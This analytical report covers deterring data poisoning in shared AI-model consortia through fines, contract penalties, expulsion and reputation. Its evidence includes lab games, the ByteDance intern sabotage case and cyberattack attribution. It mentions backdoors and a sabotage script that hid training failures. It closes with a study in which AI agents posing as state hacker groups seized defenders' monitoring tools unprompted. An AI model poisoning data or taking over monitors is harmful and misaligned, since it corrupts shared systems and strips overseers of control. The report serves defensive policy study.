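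Shorter visits suggest that some offenders adapt to a threat without giving up. Car thieves, for example, choose cars that are harder to recognise. But offenders do not always move elsewhere. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of extra policing at high-crime locations. Seven found significantly less crime, with no material displacement to the surrounding area. Changing the method may be easier than changing the place, and a contributor that knows how to poison data may need only different software to make its attack harder to trace.

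### Fines and bonuses in the laboratory

Laboratory games let researchers control the risk of being caught and the penalty exactly. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) used an inspection game to study fines for violators and bonuses for people who comply. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations but bonuses increase them.

Bonuses for clean data are predicted to increase poisoning because they make audits more expensive. In the earlier audit example, the contributor poisoned the model 10% of the time. If the consortium also had to pay a €50,000 bonus whenever an audit found clean data, it would be willing to audit only if poisoning were more common. The equilibrium poisoning rate would rise to about 14%.

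The effect of a fine depends on who receives it. If the consortium in the example kept the €10 million instead of passing it to a third party, audits would be worthwhile even if poisoning were rare, and the poisoning rate would fall to about 0.9%. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe let some players take money from others, and a third party could punish those players on uncertain evidence. Potential takers responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to the size of the sanction. This matches Nagin's conclusion about street crime, but the experiment did not require estimating the certainty of punishment from police statistics.

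### Punishment on unreliable evidence

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a committee punishes only if it is sure enough of guilt. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* that people can be much less careful. They put 192 participants, mostly students, into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units and chose how many to contribute to a common fund. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed all their units, even though each player could earn more by keeping their own.

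Players then received a report of what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the group, a report was accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise showed a random number. In most groups, players could spend one unit to take three from another player.

| Accuracy of reports | How often a player punished another | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
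| 100% | 12.8% | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 90% | 17.5% | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 25.2% | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 50%, punishment impossible | – | 8.8 | 35.3 |

The earnings of 35.5 and 35.3 are calculated from the game's payment rules. The researchers expected players to punish less as the reports became less reliable, but players punished more often, though a little less harshly each time. When half the reports were wrong, the group would have been better off if nobody could punish.

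Punishing the wrong people also made them contribute less afterward. For each penalty point they received, players who had contributed less than average gave about 0.7 units more in the next round, while those who had contributed at least the average gave about 0.5 units less. In a consortium, an honest member that is falsely accused might likewise withhold its best data or leave.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, also varied the severity of punishment. They had 339 students play for 50 rounds in groups of three, and each student contributed either all 20 units or none. In half the conditions, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing on the public record as no contribution. The record never showed a free rider as a contributor, so its only errors were false alarms. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the target in the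 regular version and six in the strong one.

| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, 10% false alarms | Earnings, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With false alarms, players earned least under regular punishment, which was harsh enough to cost honest players money but too weak to stop free riding. Strong punishment brought earnings back to about the level without punishment. The drop from 22.0 without punishment to 19.1 under regular punishment could be due to chance, judging by a simple comparison of group averages, but the difference between regular and strong punishment was statistically significant.

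Severity mattered in this game, in contrast to Baumann and Friehe's result. Contributions rose from 9.6 to 16.0 under the harsher punishment, even though the record was no more accurate. Criminal offenders often know little about the sentence for a particular crime, according to NIJ, but these players knew exactly what a punishment would cost. A data contributor would know too, because the contract would state the size of the bond.

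The experiments also favour having members vote on punishment, or letting outsiders decide, over leaving each member to retaliate against whomever it suspects. Baumann and Friehe's third parties, who were not punishing on their own behalf, did take the quality of the evidence into account. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (2015), Ambrus and Greiner found that majority votes on punishment led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, mainly because groups punished fewer contributors. The benefit remained when the record was unreliable. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016), Fischer and colleagues found that giving one player the power to punish ended the punishment of cooperative players but did not increase cooperation.

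Free riders in these games only saved themselves money, whereas a poisoner sets out to cause harm. The stakes were also small, and participants in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment earned an average of €13.67. They could learn from one round to the next, while a company might poison a model only once, after months of planning and with legal advice.

### From individuals to organisations

Tyler reports that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for crimes committed in the heat of the moment. In this respect, corporate poisoning should be easier to deter than impulsive crimes, because a company that poisons a model to hurt a rival has time to compare the gain with the penalty.

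Tyler cites evidence that rewards influence behaviour at work more than sanctions do, which suggests a larger role for rewards than the theory of inspection games does. In a study of employees, rewards and sanctions both affected whether people followed the rules, but mainly rewards affected how well they did their jobs. A consortium might therefore penalise poisoning and reward careful labelling with a bonus, provided the bonus does not depend on a costly audit.

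Sanctions can also weaken people's own reasons for obeying a rule. Tyler suggests that fair procedures may prevent this. In a fair procedure, the authority hears the accused, applies the same rules to everyone and explains its decisions. Secrecy makes it difficult for a consortium to explain its decisions, because the committee may be unable to show an accused member the data behind a finding.

The person who poisons the data may also have different interests from the company. If a criminal group bribed a bank's data engineer to plant a backdoor, the bank would forfeit the €10 million bond, while the engineer would keep the bribe and risk dismissal and prosecution. The findings on individual offenders apply more directly to the engineer than to the bank, and doubling the bond would not directly increase the engineer's risk. But it would give the bank a stronger reason to check its data before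 submitting them, which the other members cannot do because they cannot see the records.

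## Cases and models of contract penalties, expulsion and lost reputation

A consortium can withhold a bank's rewards, expel it, claim damages, warn the bank's other partners, or report it to the police or a regulator. Some of these sanctions need only a committee vote, while others depend on a court or an outside authority.

### What a consortium can impose

| Sanction | Who decides | Main obstacle |
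|---|---|---|
| Withholding rewards | The committee | The member loses only what it has not yet received |
| Expulsion | The committee, under the contract | The member may sue for wrongful termination |
| Damages | A court or arbitrator | The others must prove the breach and usually their loss |
| Warning other partners | Any member that is free to speak | The accused may sue for defamation |
| Referral | The police, a prosecutor or a regulator | The authority may want stronger proof or decline to act |

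Withholding rewards is the quickest penalty. The code inside a TEE could withhold the trained model from a suspected member, but only if somebody notices the poison before the release.

A consortium can also expel a member without a court's permission, although a court may review the expulsion afterwards. Competition law can complicate the expulsion of a rival. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a buying cooperative is not automatically an illegal boycott. It was stricter about groups with market power or exclusive access to something that competitors need. A consortium in which most of a country's large banks share a fraud detector might be such a group.

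A damages claim takes longer because the members must show that the accused broke the contract, that its data caused the defect, and how much the defect cost them. They can avoid arguing about the cost by agreeing on a sum in advance, but they still have to prove the breach. A criminal case is even harder to prove, because prosecutors generally have to establish intent beyond reasonable doubt, and a trace alone cannot establish intent.

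### How large a contract penalty can be

In the leading English case, *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is an unenforceable penalty if it burdens the party in breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. In a case heard at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing directly, but it had a legitimate interest in deterring overstaying.

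An English court could therefore accept a penalty for poisoning that exceeds the damage, within limits. Suppose that nine members each gain €0.5 million a year from the shared model. The €10 million sanction in the running example would equal a little over two years of the model's total value, and the members could plausibly defend a sanction of that size. They could hardly defend charging four conspirators €300 million each, the amount that would deter them from using Sleeper Agent. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the argument that a penalty has to be large because most poisoners escape.

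Other legal systems set different limits on contract penalties. US courts generally ask whether the sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, which leaves less room for deterrence. French judges may reduce a penalty that is manifestly excessive. German judges may reduce a disproportionate penalty, but the commercial code generally denies merchants this protection. A consortium's choice of governing law can therefore affect S, the cost of the sanction, as much as the sum written in the contract does.

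### The value of expulsion

Let V be what membership is worth to a contributor each year, over and above its best alternative. A poisoner that the others expel this year has already had this year's benefit, so it loses only the later years. If next year counts δ times as much as this one, the loss is

δV + δ²V + δ³V + … = δV ÷ (1 − δ).

With V = €0.5 million and δ = 0.9, expulsion costs the member €4.5 million, less than half of the €10 million that the running example requires. Expulsion alone would reach €10 million only if membership were worth about €1.1 million a year.

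The formula assumes that the consortium would otherwise last forever and that the member would stay. The table relaxes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Cost of expulsion |
|---|---|
| Starting point | €4.5m |
| The others take two more years to find the culprit | €3.6m |
| The member has a 20% chance each year of leaving anyway | €1.3m |
| Only three more years of membership remain | €1.2m |
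| A rival consortium offers €0.4m of the €0.5m a year | €0.9m |
| This is the last project | €0 |

A known end date can undermine a consortium's earlier projects as well as its last. If members expect someone to poison the last project, they may refuse to join it. The project before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies. A consortium can weaken this effect by leaving its end date open or by signing members up for the next project before the current one finishes.

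Temporary punishments are much weaker. Bi, Gupta and Yang, in *Understanding Federated Learning*, analyse two players who repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting. Under tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, a single defection brings one round of retaliation. Cooperation then pays only if

δ > (gain from defecting once) ÷ (loss from one round of retaliation).

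For a gain of €2 million and δ = 0.9, that single round would have to cost the defector more than €2.2 million, even if the other player always notices. A one-year suspension from the consortium costs €0.45 million.

Expulsion alone can deter poisoning when early detection eliminates the poisoner's gain. At a detection rate of 60%, the required sanction is €4 million, which is less than the cost of expulsion from a long-lived consortium. At 90%, the required sanction falls to €0.66 million, and expulsion is enough in every row of the table except the one for the last project.

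### Merchants who policed each other

Expulsion is a harsher penalty if other partners also shun the culprit. The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily steal from them or lie about prices. Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) use letters from a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo to argue that the traders formed a coalition. Members hired each other as agents, passed on news of misconduct, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member until he paid compensation. Around 1055, for instance, word spread that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with the agent until he compensated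 the victim.

Greif's model explains why merchants would boycott an agent who had cheated someone else. An honest agent has a lot to lose by cheating, because he earns more than he could elsewhere and expects to be hired again. A known cheat expects few offers, so he has less to lose and would need higher pay to stay honest. Each merchant therefore prefers an agent with a clean record, even if he doesn't care about the earlier victim. The traders also partly solved the problem of the last project by holding relatives morally responsible for each other's dealings, so an old man who cheated would hurt his sons.

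Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account, arguing that none of his examples proves a coalition existed and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Greif replied the same year, citing document counts and individual cases, that the legal system played only a marginal role. The dispute matters for a consortium that hopes to rely on reputation alone, because the traders who are its best historical precedent may also have relied on courts.

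Diamond dealers combined formal penalties with damage to reputation. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose members must take disputes to the club's own arbitrators. The arbitrators can fine, suspend or expel a dealer, and courts can enforce their awards. If a dealer doesn't pay an award, the club posts the dealer's name and informs diamond exchanges around the world. Dealers traded with one another constantly and heard news quickly, and a dealer with a bad name had few other places to do business.

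### What secrecy takes away

In both trades, people could check the evidence. A merchant could compare an agent's reported price with prices in other traders' letters, and an arbitrator could examine a disputed stone. Members of a confidential data consortium cannot do this. They may also be unable to warn others, because the contract that protects members' data may forbid them to discuss the consortium's affairs.

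Secrecy leaves the other conditions mostly intact. The members are few, sign contracts under their own names, and may meet again in other projects. The diamond exchange also shows that evidence can stay private while the outcome becomes public. According to Bernstein, the exchange keeps its arbitrations secret as long as the loser complies. A consortium could do the same by having an arbitrator examine the records inside a TEE and tell outsiders only that a member refused to pay or cooperate.

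How much this would add depends on whether others hear the news and believe it. Suppose a poisoner belongs to two other consortia, each worth as much to it as this one, and each expels it with probability r. Its expected loss is then €4.5 million + r × €9 million. This reaches €10 million only if r is at least 61%, so a rumour that most partners dismiss would not be enough.

### The ByteDance case

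A sabotage case at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, shows how several of these sanctions worked in practice. In 2024 the company dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with model training. The case did not involve a consortium, and the accusations mostly concern altered code, not poisoned data. ByteDance's staff could also inspect the machines and files directly.

ByteDance's internal notice of 5 November 2024 appears in iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). According to the notice, Tian Keyu was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training runs. ByteDance said that official projects and other business were not affected (TechNode, 2024).

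The account of how ByteDance identified Tian comes from a technical report that former colleagues published in October 2026, summarised in Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026). The colleagues date the first sabotage to March 2024, say that someone caught Tian in the act on 30 July, and describe attack scripts from his personal directory. One script reportedly made the order of the training data depend on the current time, so that engineers could not reproduce a failure, as Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) explains. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of people who had testified under their own names and found they had been ByteDance interns.

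Tian disputes much of this. In a podcast, he admitted using a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. He denied touching anyone else's experiments and rejected the word "poisoning". By mid-October he had not publicly answered the colleagues' detailed claims. Tian and the colleagues therefore agree that he interfered with some training runs, but not on how many or for how long. If the colleagues are right, a company with full access to its own systems took almost five months to catch an intern. A consortium's investigators would have much less information.

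ByteDance ended the internship in August 2024 and informed Tian's university and two Chinese business associations that share information about fraud and misconduct, much as the Maghribi traders wrote to each other about dishonest agents. A company insider told iFeng that ByteDance had at first left the matter to the university. ByteDance sued after Tian repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed other interns and complained to the police that people were slandering him.

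ByteDance asked the court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it was unusual for a company to sue an intern, especially for so much. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of the ruling. The 500,000 yuan was about 6% of the damages claimed. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. A contributor deciding whether to poison a model would have to base S on court awards, which can be much smaller than the damages claimed.

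The damage to Tian's reputation was limited. In December 2024, while the lawsuit was pending, a paper with Tian as lead author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* (Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues, 2024) explains that the committees decided on scientific merit. By October 2026, investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's start-up, at a valuation of $200 million. Tian said that the notoriety and the award had both made him more visible. Huxiu's commentary argues that the loss of trust could still make it harder for him to recruit from the small circle of top researchers.

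Tian's case shows that a person can still find willing partners after everyone has heard about their misconduct. It does not measure the damage to his reputation, because nobody knows how much money he would have raised without the scandal. In Greif's model, merchants shun a cheat because they can hire an equally good agent with a clean record. Investors who wanted a researcher with a prizewinning paper had few substitutes. A consortium might likewise keep working with a suspected poisoner if it held data that no other member could supply.

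### Why members may prefer silence

ByteDance's dismissal of Tian became widely known only about two months later, when news of it spread on social media in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported posts claiming up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated. The company's silence protected it from embarrassment at first, but meant that other people gave the first public accounts.

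A consortium would have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Announcing that a member poisoned the fraud detector would mean admitting that every bank using it may have let fraudulent payments through. Customers might demand compensation, regulators might ask why nobody noticed, and criminals might try the same attack. If the accusation were wrong, the members could face a defamation claim. They would be taking these risks to issue a warning that mainly benefits other consortia.

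Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for withheld ones. This suggests that managers tend to hide the worse attacks, although investors may also have punished the concealment itself.

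Keeping a poisoning secret weakens deterrence in two ways. The culprit's other partners have no reason to shun it, and potential poisoners never see anyone punished, though Sousa's experiment suggests they need to see punishment to be deterred. Members could agree, before they know who would be embarrassed, to disclose any confirmed poisoning to a neutral body such as a trade association. A promise made afterwards would be less reliable, because a culprit can offer to pay in return for silence.

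### Penalties that drive honest members away

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models the danger of raising a penalty too far. Consortium members who cannot rely on reputation may be tempted to raise the contract penalty as far as the law allows. The paper studies "gaming", in which a contributor improves the score that determines its reward without improving the model. Gaming differs from poisoning, but a server can observe either kind of misconduct only indirectly.

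In the model, a contributor's penalty is α, the strength of sanctions, multiplied by a score for how much its behaviour looks like a violation. Gaming stops being worthwhile when

α ≥ (extra reward from gaming) ÷ (extra violation score from gaming).

The minimum effective sanction is the highest such value across all contributors and all harmful strategies. The sanction also has an upper limit, because even honest contributors receive some violation score. Above that limit, at least one of them would do better by leaving. Kim and colleagues argue that the minimum lies below the limit as long as the rules do not penalise honest cooperation more heavily than gaming.

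The running example has a similar range. If an honest member faces one chance of wrongful punishment a year, it loses f × S on average and stays only if this is less than V. The sanction must therefore satisfy

B ÷ (p − f) ≤ S ≤ V ÷ f.

With V = €0.5 million and f = 0.01, any sanction between €10 million and €50 million deters poisoning without driving out honest members. With f = 0.05, the sanction must be at least €12.5 million to deter poisoning, but honest members leave if it exceeds €10 million, so no sanction works. In this example, a sanction can work only if f is at most a fifth of p.

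Kim and colleagues' simulations test only part of this picture. Without gaming, the model's true performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.95. When 30% of contributors gamed the score, it fell to about 0.33, and participation fell from 95% to 64%. The team then varied the strength of sanctions:

| Strength of sanctions | True performance | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.316 | 63.7% |
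| 0.7 | 0.325 | 63.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.340 | 63.2% |

Making sanctions five times stronger recovered only a small part of the lost performance. Participation barely changed, so the simulation never reached the range where honest contributors leave, and the prediction that they leave comes from the theory alone. The simulation also fixed the share of gaming contributors at 30%, so it could not show whether sanctions persuade anyone to become honest.

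Secrecy had a larger effect on participation than sanctions did. Hidden tests make a score harder to game, but they can also make honest work seem less rewarding. When the team cut public tests' share of the score from 100% to 20% and relied more on hidden tests, participation fell from 67% to 60%. The gap between the published score and true performance narrowed, but true performance also fell, from 0.34 to 0.31.

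Departures can cause more departures. In the model, each contributor stays if the benefit exceeds its own threshold, and the benefit depends on how many others stay. In one numerical example, everyone ended up participating if more than half did at the start, and no one did if fewer than half did. A consortium of nine can absorb fewer departures than a large platform. If two honest members left over a harsh penalty, the consortium's model would become less valuable to the other seven, so V would fall and any poisoner among them would lose less by being expelled.

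## The record of public attribution in cyberattacks

Members of a consortium have reasons to keep a poisoning quiet, but governments and security companies have often publicly blamed particular states, military units and individuals for cyberattacks. The later behavior of the accused is some of the closest real-world evidence on whether attribution deters, although most of them were spies or criminals with no contract to lose.

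### How investigators attribute an intrusion

Investigators rarely find one piece of evidence that identifies an intruder. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a series of judgements on three levels. Technical analysts work out how the intruders got in and what they did. Other analysts combine these findings with outside information, such as the political situation, and test competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from the first level to the last, because investigators can learn from log files how somebody entered a network but seldom why.

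Many clues come from habit, since intruders reuse servers and code to save effort. Researchers linked the spying program Duqu to the makers of Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, because the two programs shared code that few people could have had. Timing also helps, as when one group of Chinese hackers switched off its control servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that matched office hours in Shanghai.

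Intruders can fake some of these clues, including working hours and the language of the code. Their mistakes are often better evidence. The operator of Silk Road, an illegal drug market, advertised the site under a username he also used to request technical help, and the request included an email address containing his real name.

The strongest cases also draw on evidence from outside the attacked computers. After intruders broke into the US Defense Department, NASA and other agencies in the late 1990s, investigators also used intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which few private investigators could have done.

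The effort put into attribution also depends on the damage. Rid and Buchanan point out that an organisation that sees no obvious harm may not investigate at all. A consortium might likewise repair a small defect without asking who caused it, so a poisoner whose backdoor does little visible harm would face less risk of being identified than one would expect from a tracing tool's accuracy.

### Why the public has to trust the finding

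Publishing the evidence for an attribution can ruin the methods that produced it. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, distinguishes three audiences for an attribution. The victim's government can use secret intelligence to reach high confidence. The attacker knows what it did, but not how much the victim's government has found out. The public sees the least evidence, though a government may need its support before retaliating.

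In 2014 the US government blamed North Korea for an attack that damaged computers and data at Sony Pictures. The government did not fully explain how it knew, and many technical experts were sceptical. Their doubts eased after a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source.

An indictment can accuse people publicly while revealing little of the evidence against them. When the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, it described six victims and the timing of the thefts but gave few forensic details. Mandiant, a private security company, had published more evidence about the officers' unit 15 months earlier. Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should release more, because details make an accusation more credible and let outsiders improve on it.

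The public has good reason to want the details, because early attributions can be wrong. Baliga and colleagues recount that in 1998 the United States first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Nye notes that many observers blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but by 2015 the Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

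Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity has a named culprit. Attacks have continued anyway, which leaves the harder question of what naming the culprit achieves.

### Four ways to dissuade an attacker

Nye names four ways to dissuade an attacker, and they depend on attribution to different degrees. Punishment requires the defender to know whom to punish, while denial works against anyone. Entanglement means that the attacker would share the harm. In 2009, for example, Chinese officers proposed that China sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. China's central bank objected that the sale would be costly for China too, and the government agreed. Norms dissuade attackers by putting their reputations at risk, which requires at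 least some attribution because observers need to know whom to condemn.

If attacks fall after a government names the culprit, the culprit may fear punishment, but it may also have lost its tools or decided that it has too much to lose from a wider conflict. It is important to distinguish these explanations because several can hold at once.

### What attackers did after exposure

Mandiant's February 2013 report linked a long series of thefts to APT1, its name for the Chinese military unit whose officers were later indicted. Rid and Buchanan report that this activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level until nearly 160 days after publication. Nobody had yet charged the officers, so the drop looks like a response to exposure alone.

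But hackers also retreat when nobody accuses them. In 2013 the security company Kaspersky exposed two spying operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, without naming a suspect or a suspected country, and both operations disappeared. Kaspersky's published findings let other organisations recognise and block the intruders' tools, so continuing would have achieved less. APT1 may have paused for the same reason, to replace servers and programs that no longer worked. Another exposed group, NetTraveler, moved its control servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

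Nye notes that publishing an attacker's code can hurt the attacker even when nobody has identified them. Similarly, a consortium could share the trigger and construction of any backdoor it finds so that other consortia could screen for it. The poisoner would lose a method it might have reused, even if the members never learned who the poisoner was.

### The 2015 understanding between the United States and China

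The indictment of the five officers was part of a longer campaign against the theft of trade secrets. The indictment seemed to backfire at first, because China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015, the United States also signaled that it was considering economic sanctions. On 25 September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage.

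This was a change in declared policy, since China had previously refused to treat commercial spying as a separate category. Nye attributes it to public shaming combined with the threat of sanctions. It is less certain whether China's behaviour also changed. Nye thinks it perhaps did, and cites an April 2016 *Financial Times* report that Chinese hacking of US companies had declined.

There are several other ways to explain such a decline:

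- *Better concealment.* A count of intrusions includes only those that somebody detects. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers learn from publicised mistakes, so a fall in the count could mean that the hackers had become more careful.
- *A change of label.* The understanding covers theft for economic advantage but not spying for national security. A stolen aircraft design could serve either purpose.
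- *Entanglement.* China's economic growth increasingly depended on the internet, which gave its leaders their own reasons to restrain their hackers.

The indictment, the threat of sanctions and the summit all came within 16 months, so the timing does not show which of them had an effect. When Nye was writing, sceptics argued that the understanding had not stopped all theft from China, while optimists replied that it at least gave the United States a clear standard to hold China to.

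China changed its declared policy after the United States threatened costly sanctions, not after Mandiant's report or the indictment. This sequence is the most useful detail for a consortium because it fits the view that attribution deters when a sanction is likely to follow, although one case cannot prove it.

### Warnings and sanctions

The US response to Russian hacking in 2016 shows why it is hard to tell whether a warning deterred an attacker. President Obama reportedly warned President Putin in September, and the United States sent another warning over a crisis hotline eight days before the presidential election. Russian activity then seemed to slow, which the administration called a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals by releasing stolen emails. If so, the activity may have slowed even without the warnings.

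The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have since imposed sanctions for cyberattacks. To measure their effect, researchers would need to know how often the sanctioned groups would have attacked otherwise, and those groups hide both their attacks and their plans. Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, write that the effectiveness of economic sanctions and other measures against hostile acts short of war remains uncertain. They therefore simulated 1,000 versions of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, using experts' estimates of how well each countermeasure would dissuade the attacker. Such a simulation can compare policies under stated assumptions, but it cannot measure the deterrent effect, which is one of its inputs.

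Rid and Buchanan raised the possibility in 2014 that attribution without meaningful consequences would make attackers less afraid of being caught. A consortium that named poisoners but never collected a penalty would run the same risk.

### Police action against sellers of denial-of-service attacks

Researchers have better measurements of denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month to people with little technical skill. Many customers are young, and some use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games or to disrupt school exams. Researchers can count many of the attacks by running decoy machines that booters try to misuse, so they can compare the numbers before and after the police act.

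*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) evaluates police action using five years of such data and the booters' own usage figures. Their presentation of the results lists the measures that worked: widespread arrests and takedowns, the closure of a hacking forum's section for booters, and advertising. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier findings and measures the effects of a much larger campaign that began in December 2022.

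| Action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| UK search adverts warning that attacks are illegal, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on UK targets stopped growing while those on other countries rose | About six months, ending soon after the adverts did |
| Seizure of 15 sites, December 2018 | Significant fall | A few weeks |
| Seizure of 49 sites, December 2022 | Fall of 20–40% worldwide | About six weeks at most |
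| Seizure of 13 sites, May 2023 | Almost none | – |

A separate study, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 seizures. Even the largest effect in the table is modest over a year. If attacks had stayed 20–40% lower for a full six weeks, the campaign would have prevented 2–5% of a normal year's attacks.

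Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the research team, reports that over half of the booter sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within about 20 hours, and all those seized in the second wave returned, typically within 40. The revived sites had 80–90% fewer visitors, but the total number of attacks recovered, in some cases to above its earlier level. Much of the lost business seems to have shifted to various smaller sellers.

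Police also set up fake booters that let customers register and then showed them a warning, to make every new service look like a possible trap. In the booters' chat channels, some operators said they feared arrest, and others offered their code for sale and looked for different work. But the market survived, and press reports compiled by Aviatrix, a security company, include the seizure of 53 more booter domains and an April 2026 email in which European police asked 75,000 people to stop.

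These actions mix several kinds of deterrence. Seizing a site denies customers a service, while arresting its operator punishes a person. The UK adverts, which cost a few thousand pounds, are the closest to a test of warnings alone, because they took nothing away from anyone and ran in only one country. They may have worked better than the banners on hacked computers because they reached people before they bought an attack, and many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal. However, later adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

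A consortium's members already know that poisoning breaks their contract, so they would learn less from a reminder than a teenager did. They also cannot return the next day under a new name, as the booters did. The short duration of the effects is the more relevant warning, because a notice about penalties that members receive when they join may do little to deter them by the third year.

### Framing North Korea at the 2018 Winter Olympics

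During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, hackers launched a cyberattack through North Korean internet addresses. According to American officials cited by Baliga and colleagues, the hackers worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and chose those addresses to shift suspicion onto North Korea.

North Korea was a believable culprit because of the Sony attack and its other operations. The choice to imitate it fits Baliga and colleagues' model, which predicts that attackers prefer to imitate a rival with a bad record. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East, according to the US National Security Agency.

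An internet address is a weak clue because it identifies a machine, not the person controlling it. American officials must have had other evidence to discount the addresses, but the public again has to rely largely on their word. Even an unsuccessful false flag can help the attacker by slowing the investigation, and Nye argues that swift attribution is especially valuable for deterrence.

Nobody can tell from such cases how often framing succeeds. The Olympic attack is famous because investigators saw through the framing. If they hadn't, the records would list it as correctly attributed to North Korea. Similarly, if the members of a consortium expelled an innocent company and no further attack followed, they would probably take that as proof that they had chosen correctly.

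### AI agents that imitate known hackers

AI may make it easier for attackers to imitate other groups. Analysts often attribute attacks by comparing the intruders' techniques with public profiles of known groups, such as those in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, gave these profiles to AI agents and told them to act as one of five groups from Russia, China and North Korea. In 20 experiments of about six hours each, the agents attacked two simulated networks defended by other AI agents.

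The agents broke into a simulated company network every time. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used there also appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The overlap was lowest for the agent imitating North Korea's Lazarus Group (21 of 38 techniques) and highest for the one imitating APT29, a Russian group (33 of 41). Balassone and colleagues conclude that an individual with access to a suitable model could now pass for a state-backed group.

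The figures do not fully support that conclusion. Different groups share many techniques, so an attack can match two profiles equally well. The experiment also did not test whether human analysts could tell which group an agent was playing. Every agent began by scanning the network, looking for available services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring tool, although none of the profiles included instructions to do so. An analyst might therefore have noticed that all the attackers behaved alike instead of mistaking them for five different groups.

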